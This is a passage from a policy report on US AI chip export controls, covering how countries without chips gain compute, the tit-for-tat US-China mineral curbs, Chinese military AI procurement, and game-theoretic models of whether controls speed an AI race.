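Brazil was the only host in South America, and the November 2026 rule requires licences for it. South Africa was the only host in Africa. The count leaves out private and government clusters and gives small and huge hubs equal weight, so it understates how concentrated the computing power is. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) put the combined American and Chinese share of the computing power behind leading AI models at about 90%.

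A data centre's location matters legally because a government may be able to regulate AI through the computers on its own territory, an idea that Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins examine in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. This approach is of little use to a government with no such computers on its territory. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and warned that even a country that hosts a data centre may gain little independence if a foreign company runs it.

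### Renting from American companies

Renting chips is the cheapest way to start. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, renting 1,000 H100s for a year costs $17.5 million, less than half the price of buying them with servers. Renting them for two months costs under $3 million. Oracle's data centres in Malaysia would let local companies rent Nvidia chips without applying for an export licence. These companies would still depend on Oracle for the service, and Oracle would need Washington's permission to keep providing it.

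In June 2026 the US government showed that it was willing to withhold access to AI models as well as chips. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department exempted some trusted partners on 26 June, and international access to Fable returned on 1 July.

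Woodward and Rogoyski describe how businesses in allied countries lost access, without warning or compensation, to models they had built into their daily work. Under the Diffusion Rule, a French company would have had nearly unrestricted access to chips, but its nationality did not protect it from losing access to models in June. France's president said that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

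The interruption lasted 19 days and covered one company's best models. Customers who rented chips and ran a model they chose on them did not lose access, so whether a country rents chips or access to a model can matter as much as whom it rents from. Still, the same government controls both the chips and the models, and a customer's contract with a cloud company cannot override an export order.

### American and Chinese offers

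The United States also wants other countries to buy its technology. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI exports programme, under which groups of US companies can offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data centres, models and applications, with help from government lenders.

The United Arab Emirates shows what a large American deal can involve, although its arrangements began before the programme. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, after G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment. In November 2025 the United States approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42 and the same number to the Saudi company Humain. Each allowance equals about 133,000 H100s by the CSIS conversion, more than two and a half times what the Diffusion Rule would have allotted to a whole country. G42 got its chips but now depends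 on the United States for replacements and has given up much of its freedom to buy from China.

The main Chinese alternative is Huawei, and Malaysia's experience shows that choosing it is difficult. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would install 3,000 Huawei Ascend units by 2026 in a national AI project. The ministry withdrew the remarks within a day or so, and Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in the country. A week earlier BIS had warned companies that using Ascend chips could breach US export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology.

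Even without that pressure, Huawei has little to sell abroad. It cannot meet demand in China, and exporting a tenth of its expected 2026 output would supply only 88,000 H100-equivalents, less than the combined allocations of two countries under the Diffusion Rule. It could supply a few prestigious projects abroad, but it couldn't replace Nvidia for dozens of countries. A buyer would also depend on Huawei for software and repairs, and on Beijing to allow exports while Chinese laboratories are short of chips.

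### Open-weight models on modest hardware

A government that downloads an open-weight model keeps its copy whatever happens later. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that most countries with national AI projects adapt an existing open-weight model to local languages and data. In June 2026 there were also 21 projects to train smaller models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.

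Singapore's SEA-LION project adapts open models to Southeast Asian languages. In 2025 its developers released a version based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, after building earlier ones on American models. This version has about 32 billion parameters, which take up about 16 gigabytes when stored as 4-bit numbers, so a good laptop can hold them.

The largest open models need more chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes at four bits each. Storing them takes 18 H100s, not counting the memory needed for users' conversations. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, those 18 would cost about $720,000, which many governments and some universities could afford.

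Open models can also perform poorly on the tasks a government most needs them for. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a test of exploiting software flaws in which Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. A country relying on open models to find weaknesses in its own networks could miss flaws that an attacker with a better model would find.

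Countries that take this option no longer depend on foreign developers for the current model, but they still do for the next one, and Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing their best work. They also still need chips. CNAS observes that a national data centre full of Nvidia hardware replaces dependence on American cloud companies with dependence on another American supplier.

### Sharing a computer

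Countries that cannot afford a large cluster alone can buy one together. Europe's JUPITER supercomputer, which Germany opened in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. EuroHPC, a partnership between the European Union and more than 30 countries, paid about half the cost. Researchers across Europe can apply to use JUPITER, including those in small member countries such as Estonia.

Pooling chips would help poorer regions too. Ten governments that could each afford 1,000 chips could train a model together in about a tenth of the time one of them would need. CSIS expected the Diffusion Rule to encourage such arrangements. But the members have to agree on who uses the machine and when, and most of them have to place their data under the laws of the country that hosts it. JUPITER had rich members, a common legal system and decades of shared research. African or Southeast Asian governments would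 have to build much of that first, and they would still have to buy the chips from Nvidia.

### Packaging and older chips

Some countries can enter the chip industry without making advanced processors. Malaysia has packaged chips since Intel opened a plant in Penang in 1972, and it now does about 13% of the world's chip packaging and testing. This gives it experienced workers and suppliers at a time when packaging is a bottleneck for AI chips. But the plants package dies that belong to foreign companies, so Malaysia earns wages and taxes but gains no right to the chips.

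India has also chosen to make older chips. Tata Electronics is working with the Taiwanese foundry PSMC on a factory in Gujarat for 28 nm and older processes. It will cost about $11 billion, half of which the national government agreed to pay. The factory is meant to supply chips for cars, appliances and similar products, for which India has a large home market. It depends on PSMC's technology and on foreign tools, and it would not help India much if Nvidia's chips became unavailable. Even a factory for older chips costs as much as 275 of the 1,000-chip clusters in the table above.

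Kenya is at a much earlier stage. Semiconductor Technologies Limited runs a small plant in Nyeri, and in 2024 the US Trade and Development Agency agreed to fund a study of a larger one. Such a project could train engineers, which may be its main benefit for many years.

Designing chips for a foreign foundry to make takes less capital than either. CSIS imagines middle countries working together on simple AI chips with RISC-V, an open standard for processor design, as part of a "Third Way" between Washington and Beijing. The November 2026 rule makes this harder for companies in countries where AI chips need a licence. Foundries have to presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has now reduced the ways they can show this for designers in those countries. A Malaysian company could design its own chip and still need American approval to get it made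 in Taiwan.

### Bargaining power or pressure to choose

The rivalry may help countries without chips, because the United States and China compete for their business. The United States dropped the Diffusion Rule partly because foreign governments objected to it. The Emirates negotiated a far larger chip allowance than the rule would have given it. American and Chinese companies also both offer models that anyone can download.

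The history of GPS also gives governments a reason to threaten to leave. The United States once degraded the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped doing so, it kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though it was an ally. Woodward and Rogoyski see a close parallel with AI and argue that repeated coercion makes other countries look for alternatives faster. The parallel is weaker for chips, because Europe had a space industry that could build Galileo, while most countries have nothing comparable in semiconductors.

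The other reading is that the rivalry forces such countries to choose sides and pay more. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company in a middle country that wanted a larger allowance had to show it was cutting supply links with China, which often meant replacing cheaper Chinese equipment. The new rule adds paperwork for data centres everywhere, because those serving companies in China and other embargoed countries must identify their end users, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports. Delays can cost more than the paperwork. If an operator borrows $1 billion at 8% to build a data centre and waits six months for its chips, it pays $40 million in interest before they arrive, about the price of a 1,000-chip cluster.

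Each reading fits some countries. The Emirates have money, energy and a government that can make large promises, so they could bargain. Malaysia has land, electricity and a skilled workforce, but its data centres relied on Chinese customers and American chips, and Washington has now made it harder to have both. A country with no data centres and little money has almost nothing to offer either side, and the rivalry affects it mainly through higher prices and fewer suppliers.

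Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence" to governments in all these positions. This means listing the foreign suppliers a country depends on at each stage, from energy and chips to models, then adding alternatives where feasible and requiring systems that can switch suppliers. This is easier with models than with chips. A ministry that keeps its data and software in common formats can replace one open-weight model with another in weeks, as Singapore's developers did on a larger scale when they turned to Qwen. It cannot replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's in the same way while Huawei has so few to export, so threatening to buy Chinese hardware gives a government much less leverage with Washington than threatening to use Chinese models.

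## Whether the controls speed up the military AI race

In an arms race, each side increases its military effort because the other does. Two countries that both spend more on military AI are not necessarily in an arms race, since each may be following its own plans or reacting to a new technology. The export controls speed up such a race only if they lead China to do more on military AI and the United States then does more in response.

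The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with two equations, in which x and y are the two countries' levels of armament:

- change in x = ky − ax + g
- change in y = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other, a and b measure how strongly costs hold it back, and g and h measure what it would do anyway. The levels settle if ab is greater than kl and grow without limit if ab is smaller.

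Export controls could raise both b, by making advanced computing more expensive for China, and l, by making the United States look more threatening to it. The table uses invented values, with a = 1, k = 0.5 and g = h = 10.

| Case | China's cost (b) | China's reaction (l) | US level | Chinese level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Only the threat rises | 1 | 0.7 | 23 | 26 |
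| Only the cost rises | 1.5 | 0.5 | 16 | 12 |
| Both rise | 1.5 | 0.7 | 17 | 15 |
| Cost rises, reaction doubles | 1.5 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

Nobody has estimated these numbers for AI. Based on the model, a sign that controls speed up the race would be Chinese effort rising faster after an American control than earlier plans implied, followed by an American response.

Other events make it hard to tell whether the controls have sped up the military AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rule, and governments would have spent more on AI after that even without the controls. The war in Ukraine had also shown, since February 2022, what cheap drones could do.

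### Spending and language before and after October 2022

| | Before the October 2022 rule | After it |
|---|---|---|
| China's national chip fund | 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 | 344 billion yuan in 2024 |
| Growth of China's official defence budget | 7.1% in 2022 | 7.2% a year in 2023–25 |
| Chinese leaders' language | Xi Jinping says in 2018 that China cannot buy or beg for core technologies | A 2025 planning document calls for "extraordinary measures" in chips and other fields |
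| US support for chip factories | $39 billion in grants and a 25% tax credit, August 2022 | Tax credit raised to 35% in 2025 |
| US official language | A national commission says in 2021 that the country should stay two generations ahead in chips | The 2025 AI Action Plan has the title *Winning the Race* |

The second round of China's chip fund was 47% larger than the first. If the third had grown at the same rate, it would have been about 300 billion yuan. It was about 15% larger than that. Two earlier rounds are weak evidence of a trend, though, and the second may itself have been partly a response to US restrictions, since it came five months after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List.

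China's official defence budget barely changed course. It shows no sign of a general mobilisation, but it leaves out some military research, so a secret programme remains possible. China's rhetoric did harden. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of trying to contain and suppress China, although China had been aiming for self-reliance since long before then.

In the United States, the largest subsidies and the talk of a race came before the October rule, so they cannot be a reaction to China's response to it. In August 2023, the Pentagon announced the Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Officials presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people, not to its chip industry.

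The controls seem to have mobilised Chinese industry much more than the Chinese armed forces. Huawei's purchases of chipmaking equipment and the rule that half of a factory's new tools must be Chinese are clearer breaks with the past than anything in the defence budget. Washington cited that industrial effort as a reason for the December 2024 memory control, so there has been at least one full cycle of action and reaction in chipmaking, though not in weapons.

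### Retaliation with minerals

China dominates the refining of gallium, germanium and rare earths. Radar chips contain gallium, and the motors in missiles and aircraft use rare earth magnets, so Chinese limits on these materials directly affect American weapons.

| American or allied step | Chinese step |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2023: the Netherlands announces licensing of newer immersion machines | 3 July 2023: licences for exports of gallium and germanium |
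| 17 October 2023: tighter thresholds for AI chips | 20 October 2023: licences for some graphite, a battery material |
| 2 December 2024: control on high-bandwidth memory | 3 December 2024: ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| 2 April 2025: tariffs on most imports | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them |
| 29 September 2025: Entity List extended to companies at least half owned by listed ones | 9 October 2025: licences for five more rare earths and for some foreign goods containing Chinese ones |

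In four of the five cases, Beijing acted within three days, so retaliation is the likely explanation, although Beijing cited national security. In April 2025 it was responding to tariffs, so the chip controls did not cause the whole sequence.

The October 2025 measure closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. It would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence for certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Officials would have reviewed case by case any uses in advanced chips or in AI with military potential.

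The US Defense Department responded to these curbs in July 2025 by agreeing to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare earth mine, and guaranteeing it a minimum price for ten years. The United States thus reacted to its dependence on Chinese minerals as China had to its dependence on American chips, with state support for domestic producers.

Retaliation also restrained both sides for a time. In the truce that followed Donald Trump's meeting with Xi in South Korea, Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed mineral controls and to stop retaliating against American chip companies. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum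 of specialists from May 2026, described China's side as a suspension until November 2026. One contributor, Paul Triolo, warned of a cycle in which "every control invites retaliation".

The truce is weak. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that rare earth shipments remain far below their earlier level and that the truce, which Trump and Xi extended in September, expires on 10 January. The latest American rule on AI chips took effect on 19 November, the day the two leaders met in Shenzhen. Beijing has vowed to retaliate against such curbs.

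Domestic politics can also restart the cycle, even when China has done nothing new. The November rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia. AsiaOne reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and that the Commerce Department had favoured a less strict approach. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, said the scandal had weakened the argument for selling chips to China.

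### China's draft controls on AI technology

In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes a draft that would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict 26 others. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence.

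The draft is weaker evidence of retaliation than the mineral curbs. It also covers solar power and biomedicine, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) calls it a routine revision aimed at no particular country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the draft exempts access through websites and apps and technology that is already public. One stated aim is to prevent the spread of AI that can write malicious software, which resembles an American reason for controlling models.

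But China and the United States are competing in AI. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI limiting foreign access to China's best models. The month before, the United States had cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models. The timing suggests that the two are connected but doesn't prove it.

### Trade as a reason for restraint

Trade restrains the United States and China, including over Taiwan, but the controls on AI chips directly remove little of that restraint. Trade in goods between the two countries was about $582 billion in 2024, down from $690 billion in 2022. Nvidia's sales to China in the year to January 2025 equalled 3% of the 2024 total, and tariffs have since reduced trade much more than the controls have.

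Dependence on particular goods may matter more than total trade. The United States accepted the 2025 truce partly because American factories needed rare earths. China still needs foreign chipmaking tools. Both governments are now paying to end these dependencies. If they succeed, each will be able to impose new controls with less harm to its own economy, and this source of restraint will weaken over many years.

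### What the Chinese army buys

Concern about military use is the main official reason for the controls. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Elizabeth Warren said she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States, according to the transcript Hendrix published.

*Silicon Twist*, a 2022 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 24 public contracts that Chinese army units and state defence companies awarded in 2020. It identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies, and found no orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei. Public records cover only part of what an army buys, but they suggest that before the controls, Chinese military buyers preferred American chips and needed few of them.

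In October 2025, Reuters looked at newer tenders, patents and research papers and found a dozen army tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models. Military researchers were still using Nvidia chips, including controlled ones, although Reuters could not tell whether they had bought them before the controls. A researcher at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that army contractors increasingly claimed to use only Chinese hardware. Such claims may help a contractor win orders, so they are only modest evidence that the army has switched.

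Most weapons don't need the chips that the controls restrict.

| Military use | Hardware | Need for frontier computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Missile guidance and radar | Older, rugged chips in the weapon | None |
| Drones that recognise targets | A small chip on board and a modest cluster for training | Low |
| Assistants for staff officers | A few data centre chips running an open-weight model | Low, once the model exists |
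| Simulation of nuclear weapons | Supercomputers that handle 64-bit numbers | Low; precision matters more |
| Searching satellite images and intercepted messages | Data centres | Grows with the amount of material |
| Finding unknown software flaws | Data centres running the best available models | High |

Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a module for robots and drones, does about 138 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives it a total processing performance of about 1,100, well below the level at which the chip controls apply. Separate rules cover sales to military buyers, but those buyers can easily get such small modules through civilian companies.

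Language models for office work need little computing power to run. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama model, which is small enough to run on a laptop. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of later models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

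An army can also take the chips it needs first. A Chinese military order for 10,000 H100-equivalents would use about 1% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. A chip shortage therefore mostly affects civilian companies. It limits the military mainly where the best models matter, as in cyber operations. The effect on the military would be much larger if future AI systems could do weapons research, because a country with more computing power could run more of them.

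### Would a larger lead make the leader more careful?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic set out the main case for a lead in AI in two essays in 2025. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January, he predicted that building AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might devote more of it to military uses. If China couldn't, the United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead, because AI helps to build better AI.

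In April, he added a safety argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Well-enforced controls could give America a lead of one or two years, and it could spend part of that time learning how its models work inside before building more powerful ones.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model when a leader can be this cautious without losing the race. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

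Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and both teams know it.

1. If the second team lets the leader win, it can expect a value of s(1 − e).
2. To win instead, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected value.
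3. It has no reason to do this as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which means that s is no more than Δ/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. A larger lead makes the world safer and more enmity makes it more dangerous. Export controls could increase both, as in these invented cases:

| | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
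|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before controls | 0.3 | 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| Larger lead, same enmity | 0.4 | 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| Larger lead, more enmity | 0.4 | 0.8 | 50% | 50% |

In this model the controls reduce the risk only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than the enmity.

In the model, the leader's safety depends on the gap between the first team and the second, which is also a problem for Amodei's argument because in 2026 both teams are probably American. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic and OpenAI lead. Holding back a Chinese laboratory in third place does not widen the gap between them. The controls could help America use its lead to improve safety only if the American companies also agreed to slow down or their government made them.

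The lead is also shorter than the one or two years Amodei hoped for. Most estimates put the best Chinese open-weight models three to ten months behind the best closed models. America's much larger share of computing power may widen the gap in the longer run.

An experiment gives some support to the idea that leaders are more careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people raced in pairs. In each round a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely, and each unsafe choice added to the player's own risk of a setback. Players who were ahead tended to choose the unsafe option less often, and players who were behind chose it more often. Players were also more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 80–90% higher in the fullest models.

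These results are tentative. Fernández Domingos and Han found them in exploratory analysis after the data failed to support the hypotheses they registered in advance, and the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. Even if the results hold for governments, controls that make the United States more careful by putting it ahead may make China less careful by putting it behind.

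### Competition between companies

American laboratories would have strong reasons to hurry even without China. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience for profit, competition between companies, and the fact that others bear much of the harm from a disaster. None of these requires a foreign rival. The five big technology companies' capital investment in 2025 was about eight times the latest round of China's chip fund.

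Companies may still benefit from slowing down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leader's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, the firms risk a disaster that ends profits for both.

Only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, only "pacing" is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between. If two firms are level with each other and with safety research, pacing pays at least as well as racing when the effective risk of disaster is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety research relative to racing, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. For example, if racing together raises profits by 20% a year and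 safety research advances half as fast as racing, the threshold is a risk of 10% a year.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up, while the leader can pause. A lead created by export controls would therefore allow the United States to pause, but it would not give China a reason to do so.

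The two models differ on the effect of secrecy. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing each other's capabilities raises the risk, because teams that know they are close in capability cut their precautions. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the risk of disaster is 50% if nobody knows anyone's capability and 67% if everybody does. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Their model is closer to the real rivalry, in which each side can respond to the other over years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing itself encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

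### The case against trading safety for speed

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that countries should not drop their safety rules to stay ahead. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and Abiri concludes that it makes no sense to give up lasting protection for such a short advantage. Supporters of deregulation often cite China. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which its backers said the country needed to win the race.

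This is a strong argument against using a lead to justify looser rules, but a less convincing one against export controls. The controls are themselves regulation, and they restrict physical chips, which do not spread the way software does. Huawei's computing power has remained a much smaller fraction of Nvidia's than the small gap between Chinese and American models would suggest. The gap between models can also close because developers publish their models or train on each other's output, and chip controls do not prevent either.

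Abiri's argument counts against the controls if they strengthen the arms-race rhetoric that politicians use to resist safety rules. But that rhetoric was common before October 2022, and AI companies have their own reasons to use it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage will keep great powers from building an AI that could dominate their rivals. A rival would start with espionage and cyberattacks and, if necessary, strike data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

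They oppose a secret American crash programme because China would probably discover it and respond. They want governments to track AI chips as they track nuclear material, mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and rogue states. They also want the United States to make more chips at home.

Deterrence of this kind requires each side to know what the other is building and what would trigger an attack. A nuclear missile launch is easy to recognise, but a training run that is about to cross a dangerous threshold looks much like any other. A government could therefore strike too late, or strike a harmless project. Export controls might make this worse, because if China had no hope of matching American computing power, it would have more reason to sabotage that computing power and fewer large data centres of its own to lose in retaliation.

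### Talks and leverage

The controls might slow the race if Washington could trade them for limits on AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries could get advanced chips in exchange for verifiable assurances. This would give China a way to get the controls loosened. According to the paper, the agreement may look as unfair as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets some countries keep nuclear weapons while denying them to others.

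A lead could also make an agreement safer to sign. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a model in which a lead gives the leader time to respond to a breach, because the other side first has to catch up. In every version of the model that leaves any time to respond, less remains after two years than at the start, so leverage from chips may be most useful if Washington uses it early.

Beijing's behaviour is mixed evidence of how much leverage the controls give Washington. Beijing asked Washington to relax the control on high-bandwidth memory, which suggests that it would offer something in return. But it kept out hundreds of thousands of H200 chips approved for export, so an offer of slightly outdated chips probably wouldn't win many concessions.

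The controls did not prevent the United States and China from cooperating on AI. While the controls were tightening, officials from the two countries held a first meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. The first meeting was due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the two governments used different terms, with the White House calling AI "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they promised faster work on military crisis communications. The summit ended without a formal agreement on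 AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

Fear of the technology probably did more than the chip controls to bring about these talks. Lizzi Lee wrote in the DigiChina forum that Anthropic's Mythos model had made Beijing worry about powerful American cyber tools that it could neither use nor defend against. She also expected China to respond by speeding up its own work on AI agents, where it sees a chance to leapfrog.

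These agreements have so far not covered chip controls. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after the November summit. China's official account of the meeting did not mention these disputes, according to AsiaOne. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in Miami in December, when they may extend the trade truce.
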